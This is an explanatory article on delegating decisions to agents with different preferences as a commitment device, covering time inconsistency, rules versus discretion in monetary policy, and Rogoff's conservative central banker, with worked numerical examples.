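# Delegating decisions to an agent with different preferences as a commitment device

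## Why would anyone hand a decision to someone who wants something else?

In economics and game theory, strategic delegation means that a person, firm or government (the delegator) hands a decision to someone else (the delegate) because the delegate's preferences or incentives differ from the delegator's. That difference may change later choices or how other people behave. The textbook case is a government that leaves interest rates to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does.

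Delegating to someone who wants something else seems strange, because people would normally prefer a delegate who wants what they want. Political scientists call this the ally principle. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010) reviews the models behind it, in which a legislature does best with the candidate closest to its own views if the candidates all know the relevant facts and differ only in ideology. Researchers testing the principle have no good measure of what an agency wants, so most check instead whether legislatures delegate more when one party controls both the legislature and the executive. Some of the tests that Jo surveys support the principle, some are hard to interpret, and one, on American state welfare programmes between 1935 and 1996, found no link.

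Still, the principle is a sensible default, but it assumes that the delegator would be happy with whatever choice she herself would make on the day. Sometimes she wouldn't be, because a plan can be best when she makes it and no longer seem best to her when the time comes to carry it out. This is called time inconsistency, though some economists, including Shefrin (2025), call it "dynamic inconsistency".

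*Time Consistency*, an introductory essay on the economics website Money and Banking, divides the problem into two parts: the later decision-maker has both the means and a motive to break the commitment. A commitment device is an arrangement made now that addresses one or the other, by removing a later option or changing its payoff, so that the plan is carried out. In *Commitment*, Collins gives an example of each: a non-refundable ticket removes an option, while a stake that goes to a charity one dislikes makes the option expensive.

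Someone who delegates a decision can't abandon their plan when the time comes, because the choice is no longer theirs. But the plan still fails if the delegate makes the same choice the delegator would have made then. Delegation therefore helps only if the delegate wants something different at the moment of choice. What the delegate's preferences must differ from depends on why the plan would otherwise fail, which can happen for three quite different reasons.

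### The delegator's own ranking shifts

People generally give less weight to a reward the longer they must wait for it. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a small example of how this can make a person disagree with herself. Suppose she multiplies the value of a reward *t* days away by 1/(1+*t*). A reward today counts in full, one tomorrow counts for half, and one the day after for a third. On Tuesday she will have to choose between receiving a reward of 16 immediately and a reward of 30 on Wednesday.

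| When she compares them | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 | waiting for 30 |
| Tuesday | 16 × 1 = 16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 | taking 16 |

Her preference changed only because a day passed, which raised the value of the nearer reward (from 8 to 16) proportionally more than that of the later one (from 10 to 15). She learned nothing new between Monday and Tuesday, and the offer stayed the same.

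Impatience alone doesn't do this. Suppose she multiplied by a constant factor for each day of waiting, say 1/2. On Monday the two rewards would be worth 8 and 7.5, and on Tuesday 16 and 15. She would take the 16, and she would have planned to take it. In general, with a daily factor δ, the Monday comparison of δ × 16 with δ² × 30 is just the Tuesday comparison of 16 with δ × 30, multiplied through by δ, so the ranking can't flip. The economist Robert Strotz had proved the general result long before. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that if the weight on a date depends on how far off it is, then discounting at a constant rate is the only kind under which people always stick to their plans. (Weight that attaches to the calendar date itself is harmless. Strotz's example is champagne on his birthday, which is his birthday no matter how near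 it is.)

Strotz describes two strategies for the Monday self. She can precommit, by closing off the later option or arranging a penalty for taking it. Or she can practise what he calls consistent planning, giving up the plan she likes best for the best one she will actually follow. Both require her to see the problem coming. Someone who expects to wait on Tuesday has no reason to use either strategy on Monday.

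Delegation is one way to precommit. Strotz's examples include firms that manage money for actors and other high earners, and the irrevocable trust, which permanently puts property under someone else's control. He opens his paper with Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the sirens and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. The crew had wax in their ears, so the song that changed his mind had no effect on them.

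The delegate wants something different from the delegator's later self, but agrees completely with the self who appoints him. On Monday the delegator wants 30 on Wednesday, and so does a good delegate. The ally principle therefore still holds here, provided that "ally" means an ally of the person on Monday. A replica of her, who enjoys the money as she does and discounts by the same formula, would be useless because he would also take the 16 on Tuesday.

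### Other people act on what they expect

Now take somebody whose wishes never move. A teacher wants her students to learn the material, and she would also rather not spend a weekend marking. Her ranking, in September and in December alike, is:

1. the students study and there is no exam;
2. the students study and there is an exam;
3. the students don't study and there is no exam.

A teacher's students will study only if they expect an exam. She would rather give an exam than have them not study, so in September she announces one. By December, she can no longer affect whether they studied. If they did, she would rather cancel the exam, so she does. The students can predict this in September, so they don't study, and she gets the outcome she was trying to avoid.

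The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found this kind of problem in government policy. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), they argued that a planner with fixed aims that everybody shares, and a correct understanding of what its actions do, can still end up with a worse result by doing what is best at each moment. Their examples range from flood defences to inflation. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem appears even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't require conflict between rulers and ruled. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written when the two men won the Nobel prize in economics, traces the inconsistency to the planner's constraints rather than to preferences that change over time, as in Strotz's problem.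 The constraints matter because what the planner can achieve depends on what people expected beforehand.

Suppose the teacher hands the decision to a colleague who believes on principle that every course should end with an exam. He won't cancel the exam, and the students know this, so they study. The teacher disagrees with him about exams throughout the term, but she is better off for having put him in charge. If she had appointed someone who shared her preferences, that person would have cancelled the exam.

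*Delegation versus Communication in the Organization of Government* (Ludema and Olofsgård, 2006) models a firm that will invest only if it expects the government to protect it with a subsidy or a tariff. Once the firm has invested, protection adds 1 to its profits and costs the public some amount *c*, between 0 and 1. The government weights profits by β when it compares them with that cost, so it grants protection whenever *c* is at most β. Before the firm invests, protection adds only α to profits, where α is less than 1, because an unprotected firm would put its money elsewhere and earn something there. At that stage, the government would like to grant protection only when *c* is at most αβ.

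If β = 0.5 and α = 0.6, the government wants, before the firm invests, to refuse protection at any cost above 0.3, but after the investment it will grant protection at any cost up to 0.5. If the cost is 0.4, the firm invests against the government's wishes and gets its subsidy. The government can solve this by delegating the decision to someone who gives profits a weight of 0.3, because that delegate will decide after the investment as the government would have liked to decide before it. This delegate cares less about profits than the government ever does.

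### A rival tests what the delegator would do

A woman who is moving abroad tomorrow would sell her car for anything over 6,000 rather than leave it behind. The only buyer would pay up to 10,000, but he knows her situation and makes one final offer of 6,100. She can announce beforehand that she will refuse anything under 9,000, but he has no reason to believe her, because once he makes the offer, refusing it would only cost her money.

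So she leaves the sale to her brother. He learned to drive in that car and would rather keep it in his barn than sell it for less than 9,000. If the buyer knows this, he offers 9,000. The sister doesn't share her brother's attachment to the car, and her own preferences haven't changed. She gains 2,900 because the buyer's offer depends on what the person he is negotiating with would accept.

The exam arrangement takes work even when it succeeds, because the colleague really does hold the exam and somebody has to mark it. The brother, by contrast, never refuses an offer if all goes well, so his odd preference hurts his sister only when she has misjudged the buyer. If the buyer's limit was 8,000 all along, the brother turns down a sale that she would gladly have made.

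The economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) did much to start the study of such manoeuvres, saw cases like this and the woman waiting for her 30 as related. *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, his later note on the book, lists self-discipline in its opening summary alongside threats, strikes, blackmail and price wars. In each case somebody does better by having fewer choices later.

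### Working backwards from the end

We can analyse all three situations by backward induction. We start with the last decision, work out what the person making it will do, take that as given, and move to the decision before it.

Collins gives the example of a woman who can afford one film. An OK film, worth 6 to her, is showing today, a good one worth 10 is showing next week, and a great one worth 16 the week after. She has a present bias, so anything that isn't happening today counts for half its value. Next week the good film will be worth its full 10 and the great one, still a week off, only 8, so she will go to the good film. That rules out the great film, so today she is choosing between the OK film at 6 and the good film at 5. She goes to the OK film, even though the great film is worth 8 to her today. She gives up on the great film because she foresees that she wouldn't wait for it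 next week. She could solve this by buying a ticket for it today, or by giving her money to a friend who doesn't share her present bias.

The same reasoning explains why the car buyer ignores the seller's announcement. The plans "she refuses anything under 9,000" and "he offers 9,000" are best replies to each other, which makes them a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a stable outcome in game theory. But the buyer's plan is best only if she would refuse a lower offer, and she would actually accept 7,000. In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, called subgame-perfect equilibrium. It requires every party's choice to be best at every stage, including stages that play never reaches, so nobody believes an empty threat or promise. The seller's plan fails this test, but the same plan passes if her brother negotiates in her place, because refusing 7,000 really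 is best for him.

The examples came before the formal test. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson treats Schelling's book as the link between John Nash's early work and the game theory that Selten and others built in the 1960s. Kydland and Prescott then applied similar reasoning to economic policy. The Royal Swedish Academy explains that one has to model today's policymaker and tomorrow's as separate players, even when they have the same aims.

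### Hiring somebody for what they know

Most delegation is for expertise, not commitment. People hire surgeons and tax accountants for what they know, and a difference in preferences is simply a drawback. Ludema and Olofsgård point out that economists had studied these two motives in separate literatures. Work on delegation for information usually asks whether to let an informed expert decide or only to ask for advice. The typical answer, as in Wouter Dessein's 2002 model, is to let the expert decide as long as his preferences are not too far from the delegator's. If the delegator could appoint somebody with identical aims, the choice wouldn't matter, because an honest adviser and a faithful decision-maker would produce the same result.

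Recent work on AI fits the same pattern. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines when a person should leave decisions to an AI system whose values may differ from hers. Delegating every decision requires near-perfect agreement in values, but for particular kinds of decision she can rationally accept a moderate gap if the system is sufficiently more accurate than she is or can do enough that she can't. She accepts the gap for the sake of these gains, whereas the teacher deliberately chose someone with different preferences.

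One way to tell the motives apart is to imagine that the delegator has unlimited time and knows everything the delegate knows. If she would then take the decision back, she was delegating for expertise. If she would still rather leave it to the delegate, her motive was commitment. The test isn't perfect, because a delegator can want a delegate with different views for other reasons. In Jo's model, an agency has a head who can overrule the civil servants only at some cost, and a legislature whose civil servants lean one way does best with a head who leans the other way. The head acts as a counterweight, which would be useful even to a legislature with no commitment problem.

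Real cases often mix the motives. Strotz acknowledged that the actors' financial managers had other, perhaps more important, functions besides saving their clients from themselves. In Ludema and Olofsgård's model the government has both problems, since it can't trust its later self to refuse the subsidy and it doesn't know what protection will cost, whereas the agency does. This reverses the usual advice about experts. When the commitment problem is severe, the government should choose a delegate whose preferences are far from its own and hand over the decision itself. When the problem is mild, it can keep the decision and appoint an adviser who cares less about profits than it does. The adviser slants reports against protection, and the government, relying on them, refuses the subsidies it had wanted to refuse from the start.

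## How can a planner whose aims never change fail to keep its own plan?

The teacher wanted the same things in December as in September, but she still dropped her plan. Kydland and Prescott found the same problem in government policy by accident. They explain in a footnote that they began by trying to apply optimal control theory, which engineers use to steer a system towards a target, to an economy whose members form sensible expectations. They noticed that the resulting policies weren't the best available, but considered this a minor problem until criticism from the economist Christopher Sims helped change their minds.

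Optimal control works well for a rocket, whose current position depends only on what its controllers have done so far. An economy is different, because how much people save, build or invent this year depends partly on the taxes and laws they expect next year.

### The missing term

Kydland and Prescott's proof needs only two periods. In each period the government sets a policy (p₁, then p₂) and citizens make a decision (x₁, then x₂). Everyone agrees on a measure of social welfare, S, which depends on all four variables. Citizens look ahead, so x₁ depends on p₂ as well as p₁. Their second decision, x₂, depends on both policies and on x₁.

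A policy is consistent, in Kydland and Prescott's sense, if it maximises S in every period, given what has already happened and that the government will choose later policies in the same way. The government never wants to depart from such a policy, but the policy is not necessarily good. A government with discretion follows a consistent policy because it does what is best at each moment.

When the second period arrives, x₁ is history. The government adjusts p₂ until a further small change would no longer raise S:

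∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) = 0

The first part is the direct effect of the policy on welfare, and the second is its effect through what citizens do in that period. A government that could fix p₂ at the outset would use a longer condition:

∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) + (∂x₁/∂p₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The extra term is the effect of tomorrow's policy on today's private decisions, multiplied by what a change in those decisions is worth to society. (The square bracket has two parts because x₁ affects welfare both directly and through x₂.) By the second period the government can no longer change x₁, so it has no reason to count this term.

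The two conditions agree only if the extra term is zero. That happens if citizens' early decisions don't depend on the policy they expect, or if a small change in those decisions wouldn't affect welfare. Stokey likewise says that a planner has reason to depart from its plan only if people's expectations about policy influence what they do, and what they do affects others. If somebody's choice affected only himself, he would already have made the best one, and the government would gain nothing by changing it slightly.

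### Levees, patents and savings

Suppose living on a flood plain is worth 5 more to a group of families than living elsewhere. Floods would cause damage worth 12 to their houses, and levees that prevent the damage would cost the public 8. Society is best off if nobody builds there. But once the houses are built, the government would rather spend 8 than see 12 destroyed, so it builds the levees. The families foresee this and move in. They gain 5, the public pays 8, and society is 3 worse off. If the families had known that the government would not build levees, they would have stayed away.

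Kydland and Prescott tell this story without the numbers. In their version, the Army Corps of Engineers ends up building the dams and levees unless a law forbids the houses.

Their second example is patents. Once somebody has invented a drug, a patent only keeps its price up, so the best policy then is to let everybody copy it. But inventors who expected this would have much less reason to invent. Kydland and Prescott observe that hardly anyone would seriously propose deciding about patents this way. Economists instead ask how long patents should last, weighing the encouragement to inventors against the cost of monopoly. Yet the standard advice on inflation and unemployment was to do whatever seemed best at the time.

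The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences works through a similar problem with taxes. A government needs a fixed amount of revenue and can tax wages or the income from savings. Beforehand, it would like to tax both moderately, because high taxes discourage work and saving. But once people have saved, a tax on the income from their savings can no longer discourage them from saving, so the government takes all of that income before taxing wages. People foresee this and save nothing. The government then has to raise the whole amount from wages, and everybody is worse off than if it had been able to commit to moderate taxes.

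Kydland and Prescott suggest that workers who control a government might therefore vote for a constitution that stops them from seizing capitalists' wealth. Capitalists would then save more, and the extra capital would raise wages.

### Inflation that nobody wants

Their best-known example concerns a government that can raise output for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expected. In a simple version, society's loss is

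L = ½[π² + λ(y − k)²]

and output is

y = π − πᵉ + ε.

Here π is inflation, measured from its ideal rate, so zero is best, and y is output, measured from its normal level. πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages, and ε, set to zero for now, is a shock such as a bad harvest. The government wants output to be k above normal, and λ is the weight it puts on output relative to inflation. Let λ = 1 and k = 2.

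Output depends on surprise inflation because employers and workers set wages in money terms in advance. If prices then rise more than they expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more. Inflation that everybody expected is already included in wages, so it doesn't affect output.

The public may share the government's wish for more than normal output (k = 2). Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, point out that income taxes and unemployment benefits can lead people to work less than would be best for society.

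Suppose that the government has discretion. It takes πᵉ as given and raises inflation until the cost of a little more, π, equals the benefit of a little more output, 2 − y. Since y = π − πᵉ, this gives

π = 1 + πᵉ/2.

If people expect no inflation, the government chooses 1, and if they expect 1, it chooses 1.5. People who understand the government's position won't hold either expectation, because neither comes true. Only an expectation of 2 comes true. Inflation is then 2, output is at its normal level, and the loss is ½[2² + (0 − 2)²] = 4. The extra inflation is called the inflation bias.

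The government can't reduce its loss by delivering zero inflation for one year when people expect 2. Firms would find labour unexpectedly expensive and output would fall to −2. The loss would be ½[0² + (−2 − 2)²] = 8, twice as much as before.

Suppose the government can bind itself to zero inflation and people believe it. Output is still at its normal level, but there is no inflation, so the loss is ½[0² + (0 − 2)²] = 2. Announcing zero inflation wouldn't achieve this, because a government with discretion can announce it too. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, describe discretion as a rule that gives no guarantee about what the government will do later.

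If people believe the rule but the government is still free to break it, the formula above with πᵉ = 0 gives inflation of 1. Output rises to 1, and the loss is ½[1² + (1 − 2)²] = 1.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a believed rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping a believed rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Discretion | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The best outcome requires people to be wrong about what the government will do, so it can't last. But because the government would like to reach it, people distrust a promise of zero inflation, and everyone ends up with the worst of the three outcomes.

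More generally, inflation under discretion is λk, while output stays at its normal level whatever λ is. A government that cares more about output therefore gets more inflation and no more output. This is why the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 putting someone with a smaller λ in charge.

### Neither short-sighted nor ignorant

The plan fails because nothing makes tomorrow's policymaker take into account how expectations of his policy affect people today. Kydland and Prescott reject short-sightedness as the explanation, since their policymaker considers the effect of each decision on the whole future. In Barro and Gordon's account of discretion, the rate at which the government discounts the future doesn't appear in the solution at all. In the example above, a perfectly patient government that can't influence later expectations would still choose inflation of 2. The woman who took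 16 on Tuesday had a different problem, which a constant discount rate would have solved.

Better statistics don't solve the problem either. Kydland and Prescott simulated an economy in which the government offers firms a tax credit for investment and varies it to keep output and investment steady. Economists estimate how firms invest, then work out the best policy assuming firms will keep behaving the same way. But firms invest differently under the new policy, so the economists estimate their behaviour again and revise the policy, and so on.

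In one simulation, the first two rounds made the economy steadier. After the third it got worse, and the final policy was clearly worse than leaving the tax credit alone. The difference was roughly the same as having every variable miss its target by 10 percent on average. In another simulation the process never settled down, and the fluctuations grew with every round. Whenever the process did settle, Kydland and Prescott could find a simple fixed rule that did better, usually by a lot. Because the model uses assumed numbers, these results show that the danger is possible, but not how often it occurs.

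Their remedy was for governments to follow rules, preferably simple ones, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They suggested that Congress could pass laws setting the rules for monetary and fiscal policy, with each new rule taking effect only after two years. People would then have time to adjust their wages and contracts, so the government could hardly surprise them. However, the Royal Swedish Academy points out that a rule written into law would have to be simple, and a simple rule leaves little room to respond to unforeseen events. If those events are large enough, discretion may be better despite the inflation it causes.

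### Keeping a promise to protect a reputation

Governments set policy year after year, and people remember what happened last time. Barro and Gordon asked whether the fear of losing the public's trust could replace a binding rule. In their model, people believe the government's announced rule as long as last year's inflation was what they had expected. If the government surprises them, they expect the discretionary rate for one year, then trust it again.

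With the numbers above, a government that breaks a rule of zero inflation reduces this year's loss from 2 to 1. Next year people expect inflation of 2, and the loss is 4 instead of 2. So the government gains 1 now and loses 2 later. If it counts next year's losses at a fraction q of this year's, it will keep the rule as long as 2q is at least 1, that is, if q is at least one half.

A less patient government can't make people believe a promise of zero inflation, but it may be able to sustain a compromise. If q is one quarter, the lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise is two thirds. If it broke that promise, it would gain about 0.44 this year and lose the same amount, discounted to today, from next year's punishment.

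Longer punishments make promises easier to keep. *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Fischer, 1988) considers a public that never forgives a broken promise. In the example, breaking the rule would then bring a loss of 2 in every later year, and a government would keep inflation at zero even if q were only one third.

Barro and Gordon's own results are less encouraging, because in their model every extra point of surprise inflation is worth the same amount to the government. The gain from breaking a zero-inflation rule then equals next year's punishment before discounting, so the rule isn't credible if the government discounts the future at all. They acknowledge that this depends on the loss function they chose. The best credible rule allows some inflation, but less than under discretion. It allows more when the government discounts the future heavily, which Barro and Gordon expect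 during wars.

The main alternative to delegation is reputation, which lets the government keep the decision and requires nobody with unusual preferences. But it relies on the government being patient, and Fischer notes that elections may give governments a shorter horizon than the public has. A known final year is a bigger problem. The government has no reputation to protect in that year, so everyone expects discretionary inflation. It therefore has nothing to lose by breaking its promise the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Barro and Gordon avoid this problem by assuming that nobody knows when the game will end. They also mention work in game theory in which good behaviour can survive a known ending because people are unsure what the other side wants.

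The public's reaction is also hard to determine. People might distrust the government for one year after a surprise, or for five, or forever, and each pattern can sustain itself once everybody expects it. Barro and Gordon say they have no satisfactory way to choose among them.

People may also be unable to tell whether the government broke its promise. If bad luck can raise inflation too, they have to treat high inflation as a sign of cheating, and they will sometimes punish a government that kept its word. Stokey uses this point, with a comparison from Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe, to explain why a central bank might prefer to fix its exchange rate rather than control money supply growth. In their model everyone can see at once whether the bank has kept the promised exchange rate, so nobody punishes it by mistake. This can make a fixed exchange rate worthwhile even if inflation varies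 somewhat more.

### Do central bankers need to be saved from themselves?

Blinder (1997), in *What Central Bankers Could Learn from Academics*, drew on his experience at the US Federal Reserve to urge academics to pay more attention to how monetary policy works in practice. The assumption that a policymaker always wants to surprise the public is an obvious place to start. *Reflections on the Current Fashion for Central Bank Independence* calls this literature's picture of monetary policy implausible.

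Mervyn King of the Bank of England removes the temptation from the model by assuming that central banks don't want more than normal output, so k is zero and the inflation bias, λk, disappears. McCallum, in *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?* (1996), thinks this assumption is unrealistic. He believes that Federal Reserve officials would have liked unemployment to average 4 to 4.5 percent rather than 5.5 to 6 percent if they could have had it without inflation. In his view, they understand that they can't fool people on average, so they don't try. He had argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that a central bank can respond to recessions without raising average inflation, and that contracts between governments and central banks merely relocate the commitment problem.

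Some history supports McCallum's view. Fischer points out that Germany, Japan and Switzerland had low inflation even though their central banks had discretion. After the Napoleonic Wars, the American Civil War and the First World War, Britain and the United States even pushed prices down to return to their old gold parities. He says the theory needs to explain why the bias is worse in some countries than in others.

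But we can't tell from these cases what held the policymakers back. In the numerical example, a central banker who behaves as McCallum describes gives up a gain of 1 every time people trust him. He might do so to protect his reputation, in which case Barro and Gordon's conditions apply. Or he might dislike surprising people, but then he doesn't share society's loss function, and he is already the kind of delegate somebody with a commitment problem would want to appoint.

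More recent work also suggests that the problem could be serious. *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, studies a central bank that can't commit itself, using a standard modern model in which firms change their prices only occasionally. Long-run inflation rises if, for example, customers become less willing to switch between products, which gives firms more market power. Inflation first overshoots its new long-run level and then falls gradually. Welfare in the model is much lower than under inflation targeting, although this doesn't settle how actual central bankers behave.

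### Why the problem survives when k is zero

Suppose that King is right about central bankers and k is zero. The Royal Swedish Academy notes that commitment problems can still arise when a central bank tries to steady inflation and unemployment. This is because a firm that can't change its price every day sets it with next year's prices in mind, so inflation this year depends on the inflation people expect for next year.

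Imagine that a rise in the price of oil adds 10 to inflation this year only. Inflation this year is then expected inflation next year, plus this year's output, plus 10:

π₁ = π₂ᵉ + y₁ + 10

By next year the shock is over and nobody expects inflation afterwards, so π₂ = y₂. The government wants inflation and output to be zero in both years. Its loss each year is ½(π² + y²), and it counts the two years equally.

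With discretion, the government will choose zero inflation and normal output next year, since it has no reason to do anything else. Firms expect this, so the best the government can do this year is to split the shock, with inflation at 5 and output at −5, for a total loss of 25.

It could do better by promising a mild slump next year, with both output and inflation at −2. Firms that believed the promise would raise their prices less now. With output at −4 this year, inflation would be −2 − 4 + 10 = 4. The loss would be 16 this year and 4 next year, or 20 altogether.

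But when next year comes, the oil shock is over and the promised slump no longer does any good. The government would avoid a loss of 4 by cancelling it. Firms know this in advance and ignore the promise, so the government is left with a loss of 25. Economists call this stabilisation bias. On average there is no excess inflation, but the government responds to shocks less well than it could if people believed its promises.

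Barro and Gordon found a similar pattern in a version of their model where surprise inflation is worth more in some years than in others. Under the ideal rule, the government keeps inflation unexpectedly low in quiet years, even if this causes a recession, so that people don't expect inflation on average and the government can create surprise inflation in an emergency.

McCallum's answer is harder to apply to stabilisation bias. A central banker who understands that he can't fool people may find it easy enough not to try, but getting rid of this bias would also require him to go through with a slump after the reason for it had passed.

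## How far should the delegate's preferences differ from the delegator's?

In the inflation example without shocks, the delegate's preferences should differ from the government's as much as possible. A smaller λ lowered inflation without reducing output, so the government should appoint a central banker whose λ is zero, meaning he doesn't care about output at all. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed why this is no longer good advice when there are shocks such as failed harvests or jumps in oil prices. Society can still gain from what economists call a conservative central banker, who puts more weight on steady inflation than society does, but the best such weight is finite.

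### A banker with his own weight

Let the shock ε now vary from year to year. It is zero on average, and its variance (its average squared size) is σ². A bad harvest is a negative ε, which lowers output at any given rate of inflation.

The government appoints the banker, people agree their wages, the shock arrives, and then the banker chooses inflation. Wages were agreed before anyone could see the shock, so only the banker can still respond to it.

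He minimises ½[π² + λb(y − k)²]. This is society's loss function with his own weight on output, λb (a single symbol), in place of society's λ. As before, he takes expected inflation as given and raises inflation until π equals λb(k − y). Since y = π − πᵉ + ε, this gives

π = λb(k + πᵉ − ε)/(1 + λb).

People know λb when they agree their wages, and their best guess for ε is zero. Their expectation is right on average only if πᵉ = λb·k. Substituting that back gives inflation and output:

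π = λb·k − λb·ε/(1 + λb)

y = ε/(1 + λb)

The first term of the inflation equation is the inflation bias, which shrinks as λb falls. The rest describes how the banker divides a shock between inflation and output. If a bad harvest makes ε equal to −3, a banker with λb = 1 lets output fall by 1.5 and inflation rise 1.5 above its average. One with λb = 0.5 lets output fall by 2 and inflation rise by 1. One with λb = 0 keeps inflation at its average and lets output fall by the full 3.

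If society's λ is 1, it cares equally about inflation and output. It prefers to split each shock evenly between them because large deviations from target do disproportionate harm. A conservative banker lowers average inflation but lets too much of every shock fall on jobs.

### Why the best delegate is never an extreme one

Society judges the banker by its own loss function, with its own λ. Its expected loss is

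½[λk² + λb²k² + σ²(λ + λb²)/(1 + λb)²].

The first term arises because output is on average k below what society would like, and no banker can change that. The second is the cost of average inflation, and the third is the cost of shocks. The loss is smallest when

λb·k² = σ²(λ − λb)/(1 + λb)³.

The left side is society's gain from lower average inflation if the banker is slightly more conservative, and the right side is its loss from a worse response to shocks. As λb increases from 0 to λ, the left side rises from zero to λk² and the right side falls from σ²λ to zero. So for any positive λ, k and σ², the two sides are equal at exactly one value of λb, strictly between 0 and λ.

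Rogoff uses an envelope theorem, which implies that a small move away from an optimum does almost no harm. A banker who shares society's λ responds to shocks exactly as society would like, so making him slightly more conservative barely worsens that response. But average inflation is well above its ideal rate, so reducing it slightly brings a larger benefit. Society therefore always gains from appointing a banker who is slightly more conservative than itself.

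The same argument applies at the other extreme. A banker with λb = 0 delivers ideal average inflation, but his response to shocks is far from ideal. Raising λb slightly above zero therefore also helps, because the little extra inflation does almost no harm and his response to shocks improves.

As before, let λ = 1 and k = 2, and let the shock have a variance of 13.5, or a standard deviation of about 3.7. Lowering λb from 1 to 0.9 reduces the loss from average inflation by 0.38 and raises the loss from shocks by less than 0.01. Raising λb from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss from average inflation by 0.02 and reduces the loss from shocks by about 1.12. The best λb is 0.5, where both sides of the condition equal 2.

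| Who or what sets inflation | Average inflation | Loss from output being below k | Loss from average inflation | Loss from shocks | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government itself (λ = 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.375 | 7.375 |
| The best conservative banker (λb = 0.5) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| A banker who cares only about inflation (λb = 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6.75 | 8.75 |
| An ideal rule that still responds to shocks | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3.375 | 5.375 |

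The most extreme delegate is worse than no delegate here. Ending the inflation bias reduces society's loss by 2, but his refusal to cushion any shock increases it by 3.375. With these values of λ and k, he is worse than no delegate only if the variance of the shocks is above 8. If the variance is below 8, he is better than no delegate but still not the best choice.

### A delegate or a rigid rule?

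The banker who cares only about inflation keeps it at zero, so the third row of the table also gives the loss under a law fixing inflation at zero. The best λb is never equal to zero or λ, so in this model a well-chosen banker always does better than both this rigid rule and a government with discretion.

The ideal rule in the last row does better still. It keeps average inflation at zero and lets inflation absorb half of each shock, so π = −ε/2. But unlike delegation to the banker, the rule requires someone to write down in advance how to recognise and measure every kind of shock, which is why the Royal Swedish Academy expected real rules to be simple.

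Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, gives an example of how a fixed rule can go wrong. The economist Milton Friedman wanted the US Constitution to require the money supply to grow at a constant rate. He didn't foresee that changes in payment systems would make the demand for money very unstable, so the country would have been stuck with a bad rule. Rogoff says that his 1985 paper was mainly about choosing among rules of this kind, such as targets for the money supply, total spending or inflation, and that the conservative banker was one illustration. The paper found that, whichever target is chosen, the central bank should put some weight on hitting it, but only a finite amount.

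Other economists tried to get more flexibility by adding an escape clause, which lets the central bank depart from its rule after a shock above a stated size. Rogoff believes central banks made the recession after 2008 deeper and longer by failing to use such a clause quickly. But making the rule easier to adjust also makes it easier for the central bank to find an excuse to inflate.

### How conservative?

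The best weight depends mostly on how large the shocks are compared with the temptation to inflate. In the example, if the variance of the shocks were 54 instead of 13.5, the best λb would be about 0.72, much closer to society's weight of 1. If the variance were 4, the best λb would be about 0.31. When the wish for extra output is greater (a larger k), the best banker is more conservative. If k is zero, as Mervyn King assumed, the best banker in this model shares society's preferences.

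Hughes Hallett and Proske (2018), in *Conservative Central Banks*, applied Rogoff's model to the volatility and projected output of actual economies and found that central bankers should dislike inflation almost twice as much as society does. (In the example it is exactly twice, since the banker gives output half of society's weight.) In countries where output is more volatile, including many developing ones, the banker should still dislike inflation more than society does, but by a smaller margin than in stable rich countries. These figures are only as good as the model's description of the temptation to inflate.

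A conservative banker can also help where inflation tends to be too low. Central banks can't cut interest rates much below zero, so people know that the bank may be unable to keep inflation up in a bad recession. In *Conservatism and Liquidity Traps*, this fear pulls inflation below target even in normal times, because a central bank with discretion then has to trade inflation off against output. A banker who cares more about hitting the inflation target raises inflation towards it, which also improves economic outcomes when rates reach zero.

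### Closing the gap with a fine or a target

The best conservative banker leaves society with a loss of 6.25, and the ideal rule would reduce it to 5.375. In the 1990s economists found ways to reach the lower loss while still letting a central banker set policy.

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, proposed tying the banker's rewards to inflation. Suppose the banker shares society's preferences, including λ = 1, but also loses 2 for every unit of inflation. He raises inflation until his loss from a little more of it, π + 2, equals the benefit of a little more output, 2 − y. The 2s cancel, leaving π = −y. People therefore expect zero inflation, and the banker splits each shock evenly between inflation and output, as the ideal rule would.

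The fine has to be 2 to match society's loss from an extra unit of expected inflation. If people expect one unit more, output is one unit lower at any given rate of inflation. Output is already 2 below what society wants on average, so the average marginal loss is λk = 2. This is the term missing from Kydland and Prescott's proof, and the fine makes the banker take it into account.

The fine depends only on how much inflation there was, so nobody has to judge whether the inflation was justified. Walsh showed that the arrangement works even when the central bank has private information. In a year with ε = −3, the banker allows inflation of 1.5 and pays 3, even though he did what society wanted. In a year with ε = 3, prices fall by 1.5 and he receives 3. On average he pays nothing.

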